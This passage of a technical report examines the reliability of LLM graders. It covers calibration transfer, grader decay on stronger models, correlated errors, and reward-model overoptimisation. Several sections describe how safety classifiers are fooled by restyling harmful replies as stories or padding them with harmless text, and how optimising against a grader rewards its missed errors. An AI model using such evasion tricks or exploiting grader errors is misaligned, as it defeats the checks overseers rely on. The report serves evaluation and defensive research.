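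For each grader, Afrin and Shihab fitted a map on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so the eight main graders, all open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, gave 448 transfers. Four newer graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the tests with the eight main graders on a second model's answers added another 448, for a total of 1,176. A transfer counted as harmful if the map gave a worse Brier score on the new domain than the raw scores did.

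These are the results for the main 448 transfers:

| Map | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, adjusted for a new base rate | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

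Platt scaling did harm in about a third of transfers, and two even more flexible maps did no better. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 18% to 48%, because the transfers reuse the same few graders and domains. The adjustment in the second row assumes a pure base-rate shift, in which only the share of correct answers changes. It did harm about half the time, so a change of domain evidently changes more than that share.

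Temperature scaling may look much safer because the raw scores were so bad that almost any map pulling them towards the middle would help. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. Temperature scaling from another domain lowered the average to about 0.27, which is still worse than always answering 0.5.

Results from the better graders support this reading. The four newer models had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made their scores slightly worse on average and did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232, which the transferred scaling worsened by 0.052. Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new domain improved the four newer models by 0.118 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.052. One frontier grader can't establish a trend, but calibration borrowed from another domain plausibly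 becomes riskier as a grader's raw scores improve.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to correct the case mix by giving more weight to source items whose questions resembled those in the new domain, but this had no effect on the harm rate. A simple classifier could usually tell the two domains' questions apart perfectly, so there were no similar items to give more weight to. The same code worked in a simulation where the domains did overlap, which suggests that the method was sound but the data were unsuitable for it. Re-averaging over kinds of item would fail here for the same reason.

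Results were milder for the second model's answers. Platt scaling did harm in 24% of transfers, and temperature scaling with 16 new labels in 5%. The methods ranked in much the same order, and the base-rate adjustment was again the only one that made scores worse on average.

However, a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5, a Platt map fitted on the other domains cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37%. The average penalty for their decisions, counting an abstention as half an error, rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

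Some features of the study may exaggerate the problem. The main graders were weak, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 61% of the time. Every grader received just the first 300 characters of each answer, which could easily cut off the end of a worked mathematics solution. In two of the domains, the study used word overlap or a small model to determine which answers were correct. Each transfer also has only 24 test items, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pair of domains.

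### Why a small accuracy gap is not reassuring

A tempting shortcut is to compare the share of correct answers in the two domains. If the model being graded gets 60% right in both, perhaps the map will carry over. (This "accuracy gap" is a difference in θ, the graded model's accuracy, and not in the accuracy of the grader.)

In the invented example, half the outputs in each of the four subjects are correct, so every gap is zero even though the calibration error ranges from 0 to 0.3. Afrin and Shihab use a more extreme case to prove that the gap can miss calibration error. A grader gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, and in the first domain these are the true probabilities that an answer is correct. In the second domain, 75% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct, and 25% of those scored 0.75 are. The gap is still zero, but the calibration error is 0.5.

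A large gap does tell us something. If a map is calibrated, its average output must equal the share of correct answers. Suppose it meets that condition in the old domain. Then in the new one

calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − change in the map's average output

If accuracy drops by 30 points and the average output drops by only 10, the calibration error is at least 0.20. When the right-hand side is zero or negative, the formula gives no useful lower bound.

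In the experiments, the gap was a poor predictor of how Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 on the second model's answers. If Afrin and Shihab had measured the gap on the same labels as the outcome, the correlation would have been 0.44, which could easily have made the shortcut look useful. The raw scores' Brier score on 16 labelled items from the new domain was a better predictor of how badly the mapped scores would do, for both models' answers.

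### A certificate that can only reject

Afrin and Shihab turn the inequality into a formal test. It takes labelled samples from both domains, computes the gap, and subtracts the change in the map's average output and any error in that average on the old domain. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error, 4ε_old + 2ε_new, where for n labels

ε = √( ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / 2n )

K is the number of maps under test, and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. If what remains is above the tolerated calibration error, the map fails. A map that doesn't fail may still be wrong, because the test can't detect cases like the reversed scores.

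The test's margin is too large. With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44 and the test deducts about 2.7 from the gap. The gap can never exceed 1, so the test can't reject anything at this size, and it rejected nothing in 2,688 real checks. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it caught only 13% of the maps whose calibration error was above 0.10. The 16 labels are better used to fit a new temperature, which gave the lowest harm rate of any method in the study.

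### Transfers that held

Some audits hold up across tasks and languages. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini grader and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. Agreement was above 91% for every type of task and every rubric category in both English and Chinese, though slightly lower in Chinese throughout. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on free-form answers to questions about medical images. Agreement was 96.5% overall and within a percentage point of that on each of two datasets. The labels came from one of the paper's authors, who wasn't a clinician.

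In both cases the grader only had to check an answer against a specific rubric item or a supplied correct answer, so it needed less knowledge of the subject. Detailed rubrics also help with professional work more generally. In *PRBench* (2025), two of three graders agreed with experts about individual rubric criteria as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60 against 0.59). That result pools all the tasks, so it is better evidence for using rubrics than for applying an audit from one subject or task to another.

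A grader can do badly in a subject even when it has a reference answer, as the general-purpose grader in *VerifyBench* did in biology. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a grader with a reference answer had a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts. It relied more on surface overlap with the reference and often missed errors of context. The subjects to worry about are probably those where a correct answer can be worded in many ways, or where a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. The physician-assistance and image-question audits also covered a limited range of material, and the physician-assistance audit used outputs from only one model.

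A grader that does well on one set of tasks may also do well on another, even if its exact error rates change. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared 30 graders on 931 human-labelled attempts by AI agents at tasks on Android phones. The attempts came from six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the grader that was most accurate on the other five and tested it there. It ranked between 1st and 9th of the 30, and was on average 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the best grader for that benchmark. All six benchmarks involved the same kind of task and the same four agents. A grader fine-tuned on websites instead of phones was less accurate than all 30.

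In one study, calibration carried over better to a harder benchmark than to an easier one. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a simple linear model to estimate a grader's chance of being right from its internal activations, then tested it on two benchmarks it hadn't seen. On JudgeBench, the harder one, calibration error across six graders was 0.05 to 0.14 for the linear model and 0.11 to 0.26 for the confidence that the graders stated in words. On RewardBench, the easier one, stated confidence had the lower error for all six graders, at 0.01 to 0.08, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 for the linear model.

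Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to caution. The linear model corrects for overconfidence, which is useful on hard questions, but on easy ones the graders are nearly always right, so their high confidence is justified. Subject C's map has the same harmful effect on the audited subject. A cutoff for accepting claims can fail in a similar way. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the data used to set a cutoff must closely match the data it will be applied to.

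## Using an old audit on outputs from stronger models

An audit can go out of date even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a team audits a grader on one model's answers, then uses it to grade a newer, better model. The new model is right more often, which by itself would not change the grader's sensitivity or specificity. But in the studies below, graders were less accurate on stronger models' outputs, by 0.1 to 26 percentage points.

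### Why a stronger model's outputs can be harder to grade

A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its mistakes are subtle. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that more sophisticated answers need stronger graders. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give an idea of how large the effect can be in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about software, maths and logic, and had an LLM plant errors in them, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety-critical detail. A small model and a larger one then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without.

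Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the error, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which revision was better. The grader chose the fixed revision in 81% of 574 pairs written by the small model Qwen3-8B, but in only 55% of 205 pairs written by the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. A tie counted as a wrong verdict, and across all revisions the grader declared ties more than twice as often for Flash as for Qwen. Many of its errors on Flash's revisions may therefore have been failures to detect any difference.

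The grader preferred the original answer to the flawed one 97% to 99% of the time. The two answers were nearly identical apart from the error, which made the error easy to find. An audit that used such pairs would not have revealed the 55% figure.

A grader may also be too weak to solve the problem itself. To test whether this matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade Qwen's pairs. Flash chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same planted error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Qwen wrote all the revisions, so Flash wasn't favouring its own writing. Some errors may be hard for every model to fix and to notice. Either way, problems that the grader can't solve need their own error rate.

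An LLM also judged which revisions had fixed the error, and on a sample its verdicts agreed with human annotators' verdicts (kappa 0.81). The researchers ran similar comparisons on real conversations, but the kappa there was only 0.24, so those results are much weaker evidence.

Switching to a slightly better grader may not help. On the pairs Flash wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Flash itself (54.6% against 54.4%). On the pairs Qwen wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 13 points more accurate than Qwen, probably because it is a much stronger model than Qwen.

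### When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. Choosing a grader from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of those of the model it grades.

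Kim and colleagues then used one model as the grader, with its answers as the key for marking the other models. When the grader got a question wrong, right answers failed and wrong answers that matched the grader's passed. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

An invented example shows how this affects an audit. A grader answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and uses its own answers as the answer key. When the grader and the model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

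| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 900 |
| Right answers that the grader passes | 470 | 780 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers where the grader is also wrong | 170 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 102 | 48 |
| Pass rate | 0.572 | 0.828 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.52 because most of the stronger model's mistakes are on questions that the grader also gets wrong. If a team used error rates from an audit on the weaker model to correct the stronger model's pass rate, it would estimate an accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.90. The example keeps agreement on wrong answers at 60%, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that agreement would be higher for the stronger model, which would lower specificity further.

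Shared mistakes can also mislead graders that read a model's reasoning. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five models answer questions about long passages, explain their answers, and then grade pairs of answers that included their own. The stronger models were more accurate graders overall, but their accuracy fell most when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% when the true figure was 66%.

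Part of this bias came from style, since replacing two words of the grader's own answer with synonyms reduced it. Mahbub and Feng then had the grader paraphrase the rival answer, so both were in its own style. The bias grew, although they had expected it to shrink further. They conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the grader favours the one it agrees with. If so, a grader could accept wrong answers from any newer model that shares its errors, even if that model writes in a very different style.

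*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and decision models, a different kind of automated grader, made correlated errors. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the correlation persisted in the vendors' higher-tier models. The paper's results can't separate the effect of shared training from the effects of unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

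### The shelf life of a trained grader

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested what happens when the models being graded improve. They used DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style maths problems with known answers, and grouped nine models by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. The four weak models scored 0.17 to 0.26 and the five strong ones 0.42 to 0.50. The strong models were also mostly newer.

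The graders had to pick the better of two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so a change in the share of correct outputs can't explain any difference in accuracy. The weak and strong sets also covered the same questions. The researchers trained three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using explanations and verdicts from GPT-4o. They tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a grader to imitate good verdicts; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer good verdicts to bad ones; and a combination of the two.

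These are the results, in per cent, on questions the graders had not seen in training. A verdict counts as correct only if the grader picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The "old" graders were trained on weak models' responses, and the "retrained" ones on strong models' responses.

| Base model | Training | Old grader, weak responses | Old grader, strong responses | Retrained grader, strong responses |
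|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 | – |
| | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 | – |
| | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 | – |
| | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

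All nine trained graders did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the strong models' responses. Each test had about 2,500 pairs, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

The base models, before any training, also did worse on the strong responses. Their accuracy dropped by an average of 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained graders' 3.6. The drop therefore probably happened because the strong responses were harder to grade, not because of the old graders' training data. Training on strong responses still raised accuracy on them, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two methods.

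The retrained graders did about as well as the old ones on the weak models' responses, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. After a new audit, a team could therefore use one retrained grader for both old and new models.

Graders often lose more accuracy on unseen questions than on responses from stronger models. The old graders were 2.1 to 8.0 points less accurate on unseen questions than on new answers to their training questions. The retrained graders lost up to 10.2 points, although one improved slightly. The untrained base models scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't much harder in themselves. An audit that reuses a grader's training questions will therefore probably overstate the grader's accuracy, even if all the answers are new.

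The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Old graders lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on responses from stronger models, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the loss depends on the domain and is greater where questions need more reasoning.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to a frontier model that grades from a prompt, because the trained graders were small and even the "strong" models solved at most half of the problems. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of a grader that marks one answer at a time. Still, the results for the Gemini graders suggest that prompted models have the same problem, possibly to a greater degree.

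### How many labels a weaker grader can save

One solution is to label some of the new model's outputs and use those labels to correct the grader's score. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with such a grader.

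For a pass-or-fail grader, the limit follows from the two-by-two table. Suppose people label n outputs and the grader marks a very large number. A corrected estimate of true accuracy is

estimate = share correct in labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on workload − pass rate in labelled sample)

If the labelled sample happens to contain unusually good outputs, its pass rate will tend to be high too, and the second term lowers the estimate. With the best choice of λ, the variance is

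θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. Without the grader, the variance would be θ(1 − θ) / n. The grader therefore saves a fraction ρ² of the labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

ρ² = J × (a + b − 1)

where J is Youden's J, a is the share of passed outputs that are correct, and b is the share of failed outputs that are incorrect.

Now suppose that the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers:

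θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·q0 ≤ θ

Rearranging gives (1 − θ)·q0 ≤ θ(1 − q1), so the grader rightly fails no more outputs than it wrongly fails. At most half of the failed outputs are then incorrect, which means b ≤ 1/2. Since J and a can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed 1/2 for any grader better than chance.

This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. When a model is right 90% of the time, a grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 grades only 88% of the model's outputs correctly and would save 24% of the labels. The same grader would save 37.5% for a model that is right half the time. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

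The limit concerns how accurately the grader marks answers, which can differ from how accurately it solves problems. A weak model with an answer key may grade answers more accurately than a strong model produces them. But without a key, a grader that was clearly more accurate than last year's model may be no more accurate than this year's. The new model also produces fewer incorrect outputs, which makes specificity harder to measure again.

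### Giving the grader a critic

Another approach is to help the weaker grader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model graded it. In the debate condition, the stronger model also acted as a separate critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic.

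They compared the graders by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the grader passed wrong answers less often, which raised specificity by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and sensitivity hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues think that two conditions must hold for a critic to help a grader. The critic has to be better than the unaided grader at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the grader has to check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings that saw no benefit. For example, among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. When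 the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, so a critic may miss errors it shares with the model that wrote the answer.

A single critique was as useful as a full debate with rebuttals, and it takes less compute. These tasks had reliable automatic checks, though, and the study doesn't show whether a critic would also help with essays or research plans. Adding a critic also changes the grader's error rates, so the combination needs a new audit.

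### Ranking newer models

Some decisions only require knowing which model is better. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models and J is positive, the pass rates rank the models correctly, even if the pass rates themselves are inaccurate. If sensitivity or specificity differs between the models, the ranking can be wrong. In the invented example, the grader correctly ranks the stronger model above the weaker one, at 0.828 to 0.572. But a perfect model would score only 0.80, because it would pass only on the 800 questions that the grader answers correctly. The grader would therefore rank it below the stronger model, which gets 100 questions wrong.

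*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, tests whether graders can estimate the capability of models released in the following half-year. The grader compares two correct answers to the same question and judges which came from the more capable model. The researchers first compare older models of known capability with one another to learn how a difference in capability affects the odds that the grader picks the stronger model's answer. They then estimate a new model's capability from its wins and losses against the older ones. They check this estimate against the new model's results on harder questions that the grader never saw.

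For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's estimates of capability had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average older one. The error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the best older one. In coding, the method also beat this baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

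The grader compares only correct answers, so these results can't be used to estimate its sensitivity or specificity. In one of the study's examples, the grader preferred the stronger model's answer to a physics question, whichever answer came first, because its derivation was fuller. The grader never mentioned a slip in that derivation. Evidently, a grader can recognise signs of a capable model without finding the errors in its work.

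The method did much worse on the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Graders from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale. The five were actually about 1.2 units better than three ordinary models from the same period, so the estimates apparently put the two groups in the wrong order. Hiding the reasoning from the grader reduced the squared error by only about half. Older graders and comparison models also gave larger errors. For science questions and models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with graders and comparison models from late 2025, but 10.39 with those from 2023.

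Rankings can therefore stay the same even when absolute error rates change, but mainly over short gaps and between models that work in similar ways. Testing the late-2024 graders on models from their own period wouldn't have revealed the problem, because none of those models were reasoning models.

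## Adversarial inputs and outputs selected by the grader's own score

A stronger model can make a grader less accurate without anyone intending it, but the damage can be much worse when a person or a procedure searches for outputs that the grader gets wrong. Attackers can produce text unlike anything in the audit sample, so the audit has no error rate for it. A procedure can also generate many outputs and keep the ones that the grader scores highly. Those outputs may all be of an ordinary kind, and the grader's error rate across everything generated may match the audit, but the errors are concentrated among the outputs that the procedure keeps.

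### How selection multiplies a small error rate

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of incorrect outputs, and a model that can't do the task makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If a grader has a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that it passes at least one incorrect output is 1% for one incorrect attempt, 63% for 100 independent incorrect attempts and over 99% for 500. With a false-pass rate of 0.01%, the chance reaches 63% after 10,000 attempts. Few audits could distinguish between these two graders. Even if an audit contains 300 incorrect outputs and the grader catches them all, a false-pass rate of 1% is still barely plausible.

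The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of a false pass. If half the questions never produce a false pass and the other half do so in 2% of attempts, the average rate is still 1%, but the chance of a false pass within 100 attempts drops to 43%. If 1% of questions produce a false pass on every attempt and the rest never do, that chance is 1% however many attempts the model makes. An audit with one output per question can't distinguish these cases, so a team that plans to select among many outputs should audit several per question.

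If a team keeps only what the grader passes, the grader's specificity on the kept outputs is zero by definition, whatever the audit found.

### Restyled and altered outputs

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open graders that detect harmful replies. They took 100 replies with human labels, half of them harmful, and had an LLM rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report or a story. A person relabelled the rewritten replies and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. In a second test, the researchers left the replies as they were but added other text to them. These are the percentages of harmful replies that each grader marked safe:

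| Version of the replies | HarmBench classifier | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| Bullet list | 14 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| News report | 24 | 52 | 4 | 2 |
| Story | 36 | 70 | 2 | 12 |
| Request for a "safe" verdict added | 12 | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| Long harmless text added after | 24 | 28 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless text added before and after | 12 | 90 | 28 | 100 |

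With 50 harmful replies, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to explain by chance. WildGuard was the most accurate grader on the original replies, so a team choosing by that audit would have picked it, but it missed every harmful reply in two of the altered versions. ShieldGemma got better at catching harmful replies in one of those versions and much worse in the other, so the direction of the change would be hard to predict. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the added text longer, although the classifier looks robust in the last three rows.

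The first kind of change can occur without anyone attacking the grader. For example, a new model that tends to answer in stories could raise the HarmBench classifier's miss rate.

Newer graders vary just as much. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies, half harmful and half refusals, and counted how often each of eight graders reversed a correct verdict. One addition reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another reversed 12.3% of correct "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a model built for filtering. No addition reversed more than 1.2% of verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than the rate at which its verdicts differ across repeated runs on identical inputs.

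The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. A shorter prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content cut its error rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already included a warning about this trick. Asking the grader again is a weaker remedy. Llama Guard 4 gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 11.9% of the replies, nearly as many as it got wrong when asked once.

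The errors were also uneven across topics. GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on 46% of replies about disinformation and on none of the 17 about malware, so an audit of mostly malware replies would have missed the problem. Two people checked 100 of the reversals and confirmed 90 as grader errors, while the other ten came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. None of the eight graders was a frontier model, and the added sentences were written by hand, without any search for better ones. A determined attacker could probably cause more errors in the weak graders, and perhaps in the strong ones.

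### Attacks that succeed only according to the grader

People who study attacks on AI models usually count an attack as successful if a grader flags any of the resulting outputs as harmful. This selects for outputs that the grader marks harmful, so a false pass here is a *harmless* output marked harmful. An attack that makes more attempts has more chances of getting one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks such counts against 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. The simplest method just repeats the request. Another tries up to 10,000 random variations of it, and a third uses a grader's verdicts to steer its search. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled only ones that it had flagged. They judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about just 22% of them.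 (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. One grader was right 59% of the time overall and another 51%, and for some pairings accuracy fell as low as 45%. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the grader JailJudge scored a harmful output above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

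The paper concludes that graders do little better than a coin flip in adversarial safety tests. This is a fair description of the outputs that people labelled, but StrongREJECT had already flagged all of those labelled outputs, so the result isn't an error rate for everything a safety grader sees. That screening removes plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and it especially lowers the measured accuracy of graders that share StrongREJECT's mistakes.

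In an invented example, two graders each see 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless outputs, and each classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The first flags 900 harmful and 900 harmless outputs. The second also flags 855 of those harmful outputs and, because the graders' mistakes overlap, 720 of those harmless ones, leaving 180 harmless outputs unflagged. If people label only what the first grader flagged, the second is correct on 855 + 180 of 1,800 outputs, or 57.5%. A grader that is 90% accurate on all outputs could therefore look barely better than chance in a study like this one.

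The labels also counted an output as harmful if the model was evidently complying with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A grader that checks for usable content will therefore disagree with some of these labels even when it is correct by its own standard.

Neither objection rescues the attack counts, because flagged outputs are exactly what researchers report as successes. For those, the relevant number is precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. The paper's correction is

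corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose one attack gets a flagged output for 90% of requests, with a grader precision of 0.2, and another gets one for 60%, with a grader precision of 0.5. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, so the attack with the higher reported rate is less successful. Similarly, in one of the paper's comparisons, the method that tries random variations had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

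The precision has to be measured for the same attack on the same model. A single average precision would multiply every success rate by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. The correction estimates how often the reported output is harmful, which can be lower than how often the model produced something harmful in any of its attempts. It also doesn't account for harmful outputs that the grader failed to flag.

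*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 0.22, ten independent flagged outputs would include at least one harmful output 92% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a grader that wrongly flags one output for a request is likely to wrongly flag others for the same request. The paper also offers a subset of 41 requests on which the graders' average accuracy was 70%. The researchers chose those requests based on the graders' accuracy on them, so some of that improvement may not carry over to new outputs.

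### Agreement among graders

Trusting several graders when they agree may not avoid these problems, because graders can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four graders were nearly unanimous on several requests and still disagreed with the human labels. On outputs that three of the graders had all misjudged, the fourth's accuracy was as low as 17%. If the graders made mistakes independently, the fourth would do about as well on these outputs as on any others. Some of these cases could be mistakes by the human labellers, which would make all four graders look wrong at once. But the result fits the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that models often choose the same wrong answer.

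Disagreement among graders is probably more informative for finding outputs that people should label, and it is common. Zhou and colleagues tested eight graders by adding sentences to replies. On the unaltered replies, all eight gave the same verdict only 55.5% of the time, although one of them was just a search for refusal phrases.

### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning with a grader's score as the reward selects outputs by that score thousands of times. Each time, the model writes several outputs, the grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

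Suppose a model's outputs are 30% correct, 69% incorrect with errors the grader catches, and 1% incorrect with errors it misses. Relative to the outputs with caught errors, each round of training makes correct outputs twice as common and outputs with missed errors 2.5 times as common. The outputs with missed errors grow faster because the grader happens to score them slightly higher than correct ones.

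| Round | Pass rate | True accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 30% | 99% |
| 6 | 97% | 86% | 22% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 76% | 1% |
| 20 | 100% | 26% | 0% |

The grader would give any particular output the same score in every round, and only the mix of outputs has changed. True accuracy rises to 86% by round 6 and then collapses, while the pass rate keeps climbing. The audit's specificity of 99% is already badly out of date by round 6.

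*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the general result that, with enough rounds, a model's outputs concentrate on whatever the reward scores highest, unless something in the training ties the model to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares the problem to selective inference, in which analysts use the data to decide what to test. A grader's accuracy on the old outputs does not guarantee its accuracy on outputs selected by its own scores.

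Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. (A reward model is a grader trained on preferences between pairs of outputs.) They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimised against the smaller ones. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the score from the stand-in went up and then down. For best-of-n it followed

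R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

Ordinary random error isn't enough to make true quality fall as the grader's score rises. If quality and the grader's error were independent and both normally distributed, part of every gain in score would come from the error, but true quality would still keep rising. A fall requires something more, such as a rare kind of bad output that scores higher than good ones.

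More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a reward model can bear if its training data contains M comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where K is the KL divergence. Once K passes log M or so, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of about 1.4. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, though another large reward model again stood in for people. For an LLM that grades from a prompt there is no obvious M to put into it, so it gives the shape of the limit rather than a safe number of training steps.

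### An accurate grader can still be a bad target

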